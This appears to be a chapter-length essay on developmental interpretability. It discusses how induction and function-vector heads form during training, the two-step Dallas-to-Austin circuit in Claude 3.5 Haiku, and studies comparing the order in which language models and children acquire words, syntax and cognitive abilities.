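Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) note in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that researchers had good evidence that induction heads exist but knew relatively little about how they emerge. The circuit needs at least three parts: a record of the previous token, a way to match it and a way to copy what follows. A sudden change during training might suggest that the network completes these parts one after another and that the circuit starts working when the last is in place.

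But a sudden change can also occur if all three parts grow together, as the two sets of weights did in Saxe and colleagues' network. Suppose the circuit's effect is a × b × c, with one factor for each part, so that each factor grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.1, each at first grows at a rate of 0.01, and they take 9 units of time to reach 1, ignoring the slowdown as the error shrinks. If a is 1 from the start, b and c at first grow at a rate of 0.1 and take 2.3 units. This model reproduces both the wait before the change and the earlier change when the record of the previous token is provided from the start, without requiring any part to be learned before the others.

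In a real model, some parts of a circuit may be more useful on their own than others. A record of the previous token could help predict common three-word phrases before any induction head exists, so the previous-token head would tend to form first. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) examined a simpler case, a two-layer network that saw items paired with labels. The first layer combined each item with its label, and the second matched an item and copied its label. This circuit emerged in a single phase, as one would expect if combining items with labels brought no benefit until the second layer could use the result.

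How researchers define "formed" can also affect the order. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models, each with about a billion total or active parameters. It counts a previous-token head as formed when a measure of its selectivity exceeds 100, but an induction head when the same kind of measure reaches 50. Any difference between the two formation dates therefore partly reflects the different thresholds.

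The same work found that the heads responsible for induction change during training. Induction appeared by about 6 billion tokens in one model, 10 billion in another and no later than 20 billion in the third, but different heads performed it later in all three. The induction heads in a finished model may therefore not be the ones that first produced the ability, so tracing those heads back through training can miss the original circuit.

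### Induction heads that become something else

Many tasks require more than copying. If a prompt lists "hot, cold", "big, small" and "fast", the right continuation is "slow", which has not appeared before. Function-vector heads help with tasks like this by producing a set of numbers that represents the task (in this case, giving a word's opposite). Later layers then apply it to the new word.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. This procedure is close to the test for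 the organisation condition. In most of the models, adding the combined output of the best function-vector heads restored most of the lost accuracy.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

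Induction heads clearly appear before function-vector heads, although the researchers looked at only eight saved copies of each model. This order doesn't show that function-vector heads need induction heads to develop, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A head could also score lower on induction because it now does several jobs, a possibility the researchers consider but think less likely. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop, which would be a proper test of dependence.

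Even if induction has to come first, the finished mechanism isn't built on it. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy on new tasks as they did when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads but sparing the strongest induction heads did much more damage. The later ability therefore fails the definition test with respect to induction. A head that stops copying and starts representing tasks has replaced one function with another, much as Lo replaced repeated doubling with recall.

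These results seem to contradict those of Olsson and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers on tasks shown by examples, while Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier later tokens were to predict. On that second measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. They also had to separate the two kinds of head, because a head's induction and function-vector scores are correlated. When they removed the strongest induction heads without sparing those that were also function-vector heads, performance on new tasks fell further, which made induction appear more important than it was.

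### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then recalls its capital, as a person might, and that it also uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

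They used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had tested on a smaller, 18-layer model. They first trained a replacement model, which imitates the original's layers of ordinary units using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. Finally, they manually grouped features with similar meanings.

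For this prompt, the "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" features. The "capital" features activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group together promoted "Austin". There was also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the group for capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the group for capitals but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the group for capitals, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

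The most informative experiment changed the middle step. The researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland and left the word "Dallas" in the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". It therefore passes the test for the organisation condition, as the calculating program did when its adder returned 6 instead of 5. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger change, which may mean that such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

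Non-arbitrariness is less clear. The model has to work out the state before naming its capital, but the final step might only find a word that is both connected with Texas and the name of a capital. That combination is the same in either order, like the snake's heat and light. Replacing Texas with California would produce Sacramento even then. A stricter test would use a relation that has a direction. For instance, if a model has learned that one country invaded another, its answers should change when the two countries switch roles, even though the same three concepts are active.

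### Shortcuts and backups

Removing a part is a poor test of whether a model uses it when a shortcut also leads to the answer. Changing the part's output can reveal a contribution that removal would miss. Suppose that the path through Texas contributes 6 towards "Austin", the shortcut contributes 4, and the strongest rival answer has 3. Removing Texas leaves "Austin" ahead by 4 to 3, so Texas appears unnecessary even though it supplied more than half of the support. Replacing Texas with California gives "Sacramento" 6 and leaves "Austin" with 4, so the answer changes to "Sacramento".

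Suppression experiments can also overstate how much a model relies on a path. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value rather than to zero, which pushes the model away from the concept. If the Texas path contributed −6 instead of 0, it would cancel the shortcut as well, and the model could fail even though the shortcut alone would normally have been enough. Their experiments show that the model can use the two-step path, but not how much its usual answer depends on it.

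A backup can similarly hide a part's role in a circuit. Several heads may do the same job at once. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes an induction circuit with two previous-token heads and two induction heads, so the circuit may still work after losing one of either kind. A head could also stay mostly inactive until another fails. Later heads read the running set of numbers, so they could respond to an earlier head's missing contribution without further training.

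If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing just one has no effect, but removing both stops the behaviour. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute. The largest Pythia model that Yin and Steinhardt tested has 1,024 heads, which makes 523,776 pairs, and a backup head might have its own backup, which testing pairs would miss. This problem did not arise with the mice's left presses, because an observer could see at once that nothing had replaced them.

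### What replacement models leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are cases where it worked. The two steps from Dallas to Austin are therefore evidence that a large model can contain such a circuit, but not that most of its answers come from one. This example is compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that models didn't use later layers for longer chains of facts, since a chain of two facts may need only a few layers.

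The replacement model is also an imperfect copy of the original, and the researchers correct for the differences by adding terms that have no interpretation. It reuses the original's attention weights, so the analysis doesn't show how they are computed. This may matter little for the Dallas prompt, but it would leave out the most important part of the induction circuit, in which one head's output determines where another attends.

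Some tests on internal features are less independent of the graph than they seem. The researchers hold the activity before a chosen layer at values they set, so effects on features before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, so the answer "Sacramento" counts as stronger evidence than any arrow in the graph.

The graph doesn't show how the model learned the two steps. It might have learned that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and only later combined them. Or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin first, and kept it as a shortcut when the two-step path developed. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the analysis on copies of the model saved during training. They could also train a model on text that never mentions which state a particular city is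 in, and test whether it can still name that state's capital.

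## The order in which language models and children acquire abilities

Researchers can find out when a model acquired an ability without knowing which circuit produces it. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and give each one the same tests. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) examines how a model learns to connect "what" with "eat" in questions like "What did she eat?". It uses 19 checkpoints of a model trained on up to 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by about age twelve. Testing a child as thoroughly would itself teach the child something.

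Researchers also have to decide what counts as acquiring an ability, and their choice can reverse the order. They can use an absolute threshold, which is a fixed score such as 80%, or a relative threshold, which is a share of the model's own final score, such as 90% of it. Suppose a model scores 54% on task A and 80% on task B after 1,000 steps, and eventually scores 58% and 95%. By the relative threshold, at 1,000 steps it has acquired A, which requires 52.2%, but not B, which requires 85.5%. By the absolute threshold, it has acquired B and will never acquire A.

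### Which words come first

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four language models: two transformers and two LSTMs, an older type. About 200 times during training, they tested each model on 611 words from a checklist that parents use to report which words their child says. They measured surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gives the word where it actually occurs. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance level to the lowest value the model reached. For children, they defined the age of acquisition as the age at which half of them said the word.

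This threshold is relative. If chance is 15 bits, a word that ends at 5 bits counts as learned at 10, when the model gives it a probability of about one in a thousand. A word that ends at 11 bits counts as learned at 13, or about one in eight thousand.

| Property of the word | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Learned earlier | Learned earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | Learned later, except in one LSTM | Learned later |
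| Has more letters | Learned earlier | Learned later |
| More concrete | No clear effect | Learned earlier |
| Variation explained by frequency alone | 91–94% | 1% |

The order in which the models learn words depends almost entirely on how often each word occurs in their training text. The 1% for children understates the importance of frequency, because children are late to say very common words like "the". When Chang and Bergen accounted for the type of word and its other properties, children did learn frequent words earlier. But all five properties they examined, including the type of word, explained only 43% of the variation in children, against at least 92% in the models. Children also learn nouns before verbs and adjectives, while the two models that predicted words only from the preceding text learned nouns later. The measures for children and models are not exactly equivalent, since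 a child has to say the word and a model only has to predict it.

None of this is evidence of a hierarchy, because "dog" isn't part of "walk". A better candidate is the finding that the models' predictions first matched how common each word is, and later how often it follows the word before it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, cite a 2025 study by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen for the more general pattern, that models learn the statistics of shorter word sequences before those of longer ones. However, this is another of Brainerd's measurement sequences. The overall frequency of a word b follows from its frequency after each word a:

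P(b) = Σ_a P(a) P(b | a)

A model that correctly predicts every word from the one before it also predicts each word as often as it occurs, so it can't learn word pairs before single words.

### Syntax in 48 models and 54 children

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 models with the GPT-2 architecture on the same Wikipedia text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Every 100 steps, they tested each model on 96 sets of sentence pairs, checking whether it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. By the end of training, all the models scored above chance on 64 of the sets. For each model, the researchers ranked these 64 sets by when it reached 90% of its final accuracy on them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743, so the order doesn't depend much on chance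 events in training.

To compare the models with children, the researchers used earlier recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six. Children first produce simple sentences, then questions such as "What sound does a cow make?", and then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". The researchers tested whether the models made verbs agree with their subjects in each of these structures, and 46 of the 48 models passed the tests in the children's order.

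Evanson and colleagues calculate that this would be almost impossible by chance, but their calculation treats the 48 models as independent. The models shared a design and a training text, so they would probably have agreed on some order anyway. Three structures can be learned in only six orders, so an order they all share has a one-in-six chance of matching the children's. The agreement among 46 models is therefore weak evidence that models and children learn in the same order, though it is strong evidence that the models' order is stable.

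The models may not have acquired relative clauses. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose the right verb by matching it to "lady", because both nouns are singular. When the nearby noun and the subject differed in number, the models did no better than chance on relative clauses. They had learned a shortcut that works for some sentences. A larger GPT-2 model trained on much more text got over 75% of these harder cases right.

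The study also tested whether a model has to master one skill before it begins to learn the next. When the researchers divided the 64 sets into early, middle and late groups, 95% of the tests in all three groups were already improving within the first 300 steps. The models therefore did not have to master the simple structures before making progress on the complex ones. But some of the early progress may have come from shortcuts, such as a preference for plural verbs, which the models had at the start of training. If so, the skills themselves might still have developed one after another.

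### From grammar to reasoning

Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the comparison beyond language. They tested 154 checkpoints of each of eight Pythia models on grammar, number, categories and a text version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that involves finding the pattern in a grid of shapes. The models improved most in grammar between about 250 million and 7 billion training tokens, and in reasoning between 1 and 20 billion. Children also learn to speak before they get better at such puzzles, but Shah and colleagues call the match between models and children weak.

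The two periods overlap for 6 billion tokens, so they are not separate stages. The models also train on far more language than a child hears. By an estimate that Chang and Bergen cite, children hear about 13,000 words a day, and at that rate a person would need over 50 years to hear 250 million words. Two of the four tests also don't measure ability in the usual sense. A model could do well on the number test, for instance, and still be bad at arithmetic, because the test checks whether the model represents 2 and 3 as more alike than 2 and 9, as people seem to.

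All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, which could have produced the sequence in which their abilities appeared. Shah and colleagues think this is unlikely. The 48 GPT-2 models were trained on text in different orders and still gave consistent results, which supports their view, at least for grammar.

The studies up to 2024 compared abilities that differ in many ways, so they couldn't show whether a complex skill emerges after the simpler skills it combines. Liu and colleagues designed their tasks to test this and to find out whether discrete skills, like the quanta described earlier, depend on one another. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals. The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", combined simple ones. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each of ten models from four families, with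 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

With an absolute threshold of 80%, the models learned the tasks in similar orders. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, translation, and then the harder and combined tasks. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, although some models were trained mostly on code and others mostly on ordinary text. With relative thresholds, the orders were much less similar. Evanson and colleagues found a shared order with a relative threshold, but their models differed far less from one another.

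The combined task appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases it appeared before one of its parts, and in three before both. Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that combined tasks usually come after their components, but there are reasons to expect this even if models don't build on the parts. As with 3 × (4 + 1), the scoring alone makes a two-step task reach 80% later than either step. The 54 cases also include ties, which should be common with so few checkpoints. Models never learned most of the tasks that involved reversing a word. If these were counted as appearing last, as they were in the correlations, some of the 54 cases are tasks that models never learned.

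The 22 exceptions are therefore more informative. If a model can turn a word into its "-ing" form and capitalise the result before it can reliably do one of these steps alone, either it doesn't use that step in the combined task or the separate test underestimates its ability. In all three cases where the combined task was learned before either part, the task involved finding the first letter of a word.

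Liu and colleagues also predicted how a model's score on a combined task would change during training, using tasks that the finished model represents in a similar way. The predictions were good when these included other combined tasks, but the average error rose by 0.135, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they included only simple ones. Combined tasks therefore share something that their parts lack. They may all require an ability to combine steps, which a model would have to learn separately.

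### Training on as much text as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 10 or 100 million words, about as much language as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best entries and related models. On BLiMP, the largest of the grammar tests that Evanson and colleagues drew on, the best model scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, while individual people score about 90%. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on structures that linguists consider especially hard to learn from examples, and barely above chance on forming questions.

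To test whether order matters, several teams trained language models on sentences ordered from easy to hard, ranked by length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical depth. This did not consistently help. Choosing the next text based on the model's own responses had a much larger effect. Models therefore don't seem to need simple sentences presented before complex ones. But shuffled text contains simple sentences throughout, so a model can still learn from those first. Testing whether simple sentences are a prerequisite would require training models without them.

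The type of text seems to matter little. A GPT-2 model got the same BLiMP score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that these models and children learn in different ways. Training also repeats the same text up to ten times, so a dataset of 100 million words can mean a billion words of training. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) are more optimistic in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, where they found that models trained on realistic amounts of language represent many constructions (pairings of a form with a meaning), including some that look identical. The two results are compatible, since a model can distinguish many constructions and still fail on the hardest ones.

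### Passing later tests and failing earlier ones

If higher abilities include lower ones, a model that has the higher ability should also pass tests of the lower one. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 230 models that accept pictures as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities and assigned each ability to one of Piaget's stages. The table gives some of the percentage scores for people and two OpenAI models.

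| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Sensorimotor | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Working out what others see | Concrete | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Conservation | Concrete | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Working out what others want | Formal | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Using tools | Formal | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Both models matched or beat people on some abilities from the last stage and did much worse on abilities from earlier stages. Larger models were better at the later abilities, but size helped much less with seven of the nine earlier ones. Larger models were worse at working out what others see. QVQ-72B-Preview, an open model, was an exception to the pattern, scoring 83% on what others see and 31% on what others want.

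Li and colleagues also report that scores on several early abilities were only weakly correlated with scores on later ones, and conclude that the early abilities don't support the later ones in these models. Yet they found that most of the 12 abilities predicted scores on other, more advanced benchmarks. Neither correlation is a good test of inclusion. If A is a prerequisite for B, many models may have A without B, which weakens the correlation. Models that are better overall may also score higher on both A and B even if neither depends on the other. A model that has B without A would be better evidence against inclusion, and o1 seems to be such a model.

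Whether o1 shows this depends on whether working out what someone wants includes working out what they see. The first is not defined in terms of the second, the way 3 × (4 + 1) is defined in terms of adding. The benchmark's order comes from theories of human development, and some of its assignments are debatable. For example, it puts tool use in the formal stage, although toddlers use spoons. The uneven scores are therefore evidence against a universal order of acquisition, but they don't show that a model can perform a higher-order action without being able to perform its parts. The exceptions among the combined word tasks come closer to showing that, because the parts of those tasks are known.

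To test whether models understood the questions they got right, the researchers altered 45 of those questions so that the opposite answer became correct. One could, for example, replace a photograph of a bridge that only looks narrower in the distance with one of a bridge that really narrows. Almost no model did equally well on both versions. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered ones, which suggests that they were responding to a familiar kind of picture.

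However, briefly explaining the concept behind a question raised accuracy by over 6%. Some failures may therefore have come from not recognising what the question was about, as may happen to children in conservation tests.

The newest models in this comparison date from around early 2025, so the scores don't show that current models have the same weaknesses.

### Giving a model a mental age

Other researchers have given models an overall level of development. Wang, Yuan and colleagues wrote 1,220 questions on ten abilities from Piaget's theory for their benchmark, *CogLM* (2024), and concluded that GPT-4 was comparable to a 20-year-old. They tested only finished models, so the result doesn't show the order in which GPT-4 acquired these abilities. A single age also can't show unevenness like that in the table above.

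Commons's definition of a stage would also hide failures at lower orders, since a model that solved order-10 problems but failed order-7 ones would be at stage 10. This may rarely matter for children, but researchers testing a model would need to report its scores at every order and correct for guessing.

Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 5.0 and three other systems tests designed for children and students (*Species of Mind*, preprint). In one test, each row and column of a grid has to contain a square, a triangle, a circle and a cross, and the child works out which shape is missing. Some problems require attention to one dimension of the grid and others to two, and one has no single right answer. The researchers gave the systems this test first as a PDF and then as screenshots. These are ChatGPT's and the children's scores, in per cent.

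| Problem | ChatGPT, PDF | ChatGPT, screenshots | Age 5 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 25 | 100 | 46 | 87 |
| Two dimensions | 50 | 100 | 37 | 94 |
| No single answer | 0 | 100 | 28 | 82 |

In the PDF results, ChatGPT did worse than five-year-olds on the easiest problems and better on harder ones, which made it seem to lack a foundation. The screenshots show that it could solve all of them. Brainerd warned about this error, in which a learner has a skill but fails the test, and it can make a hierarchy seem to be missing. There were also only about four problems of each main type, so scores of 25% and 50% differ by a single answer.

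The same systems did very well in language, and ChatGPT and Gemini matched or exceeded university students in mathematics and causal reasoning. All four were weaker on visual and spatial tasks. *Profiles of Mind* (preprint, July 2026) reports much the same results for the same four systems. It appears to describe the same comparison, so it doesn't show whether newer versions are still weaker on visual and spatial tasks.

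### Why the orders differ

Word frequency in the training text is the best-supported explanation for the order in which models learn words. Frequency may also explain the order in which they learn grammatical structures, but simple sentences are both more common and less complex than nested ones, so researchers can't tell from the order alone whether frequency or complexity is the cause. They could separate the two by training models on text in which nested sentences are as common as simple ones.

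Children also see, touch and move among the things that words refer to. This would explain why they learn concrete words early and why models that learn only from text do not. It might also explain the models' weakness on spatial tasks, but the results with screenshots show that a problem with the format can easily be mistaken for a lack of experience.

Memorised answers could make models look more advanced than they are, especially on classic tasks that many textbooks describe. The altered questions suggest that such shortcuts are common, but can't show whether a model had seen a particular question before.

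*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises the similarities instead, and suggests that the hierarchical structure of language may lead any learner, biological or artificial, to learn in a similar order. Some of its evidence comes from asking fully trained models to speak like children of various ages, which tests what the models know about children rather than how the models developed. The order shared among models is better evidence, but those models all learned by predicting words in large amounts of text. The differences in word learning suggest that the structure of language allows considerable variation in the order of learning.

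It's also possible that stage theories describe an order that only human learners need to follow. But children's abilities within one of Piaget's stages develop unevenly too, so uneven abilities are not unique to machines.

A model that acquires abilities in a different order may still have a hierarchy. It could first memorise the answers to a combined task, later learn the parts, and then begin to use those parts because they also work for new examples. This order would not fit a stage theory, but the finished mechanism could still meet all three conditions.

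Failing a separate test of one part of an ability also doesn't prove that the part is missing. Many people form questions correctly but couldn't identify the main verb if asked. A model may likewise compute an intermediate result but be unable to report it. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change that result inside the model, as they did when they replaced Texas with California, and see whether the answer changes.
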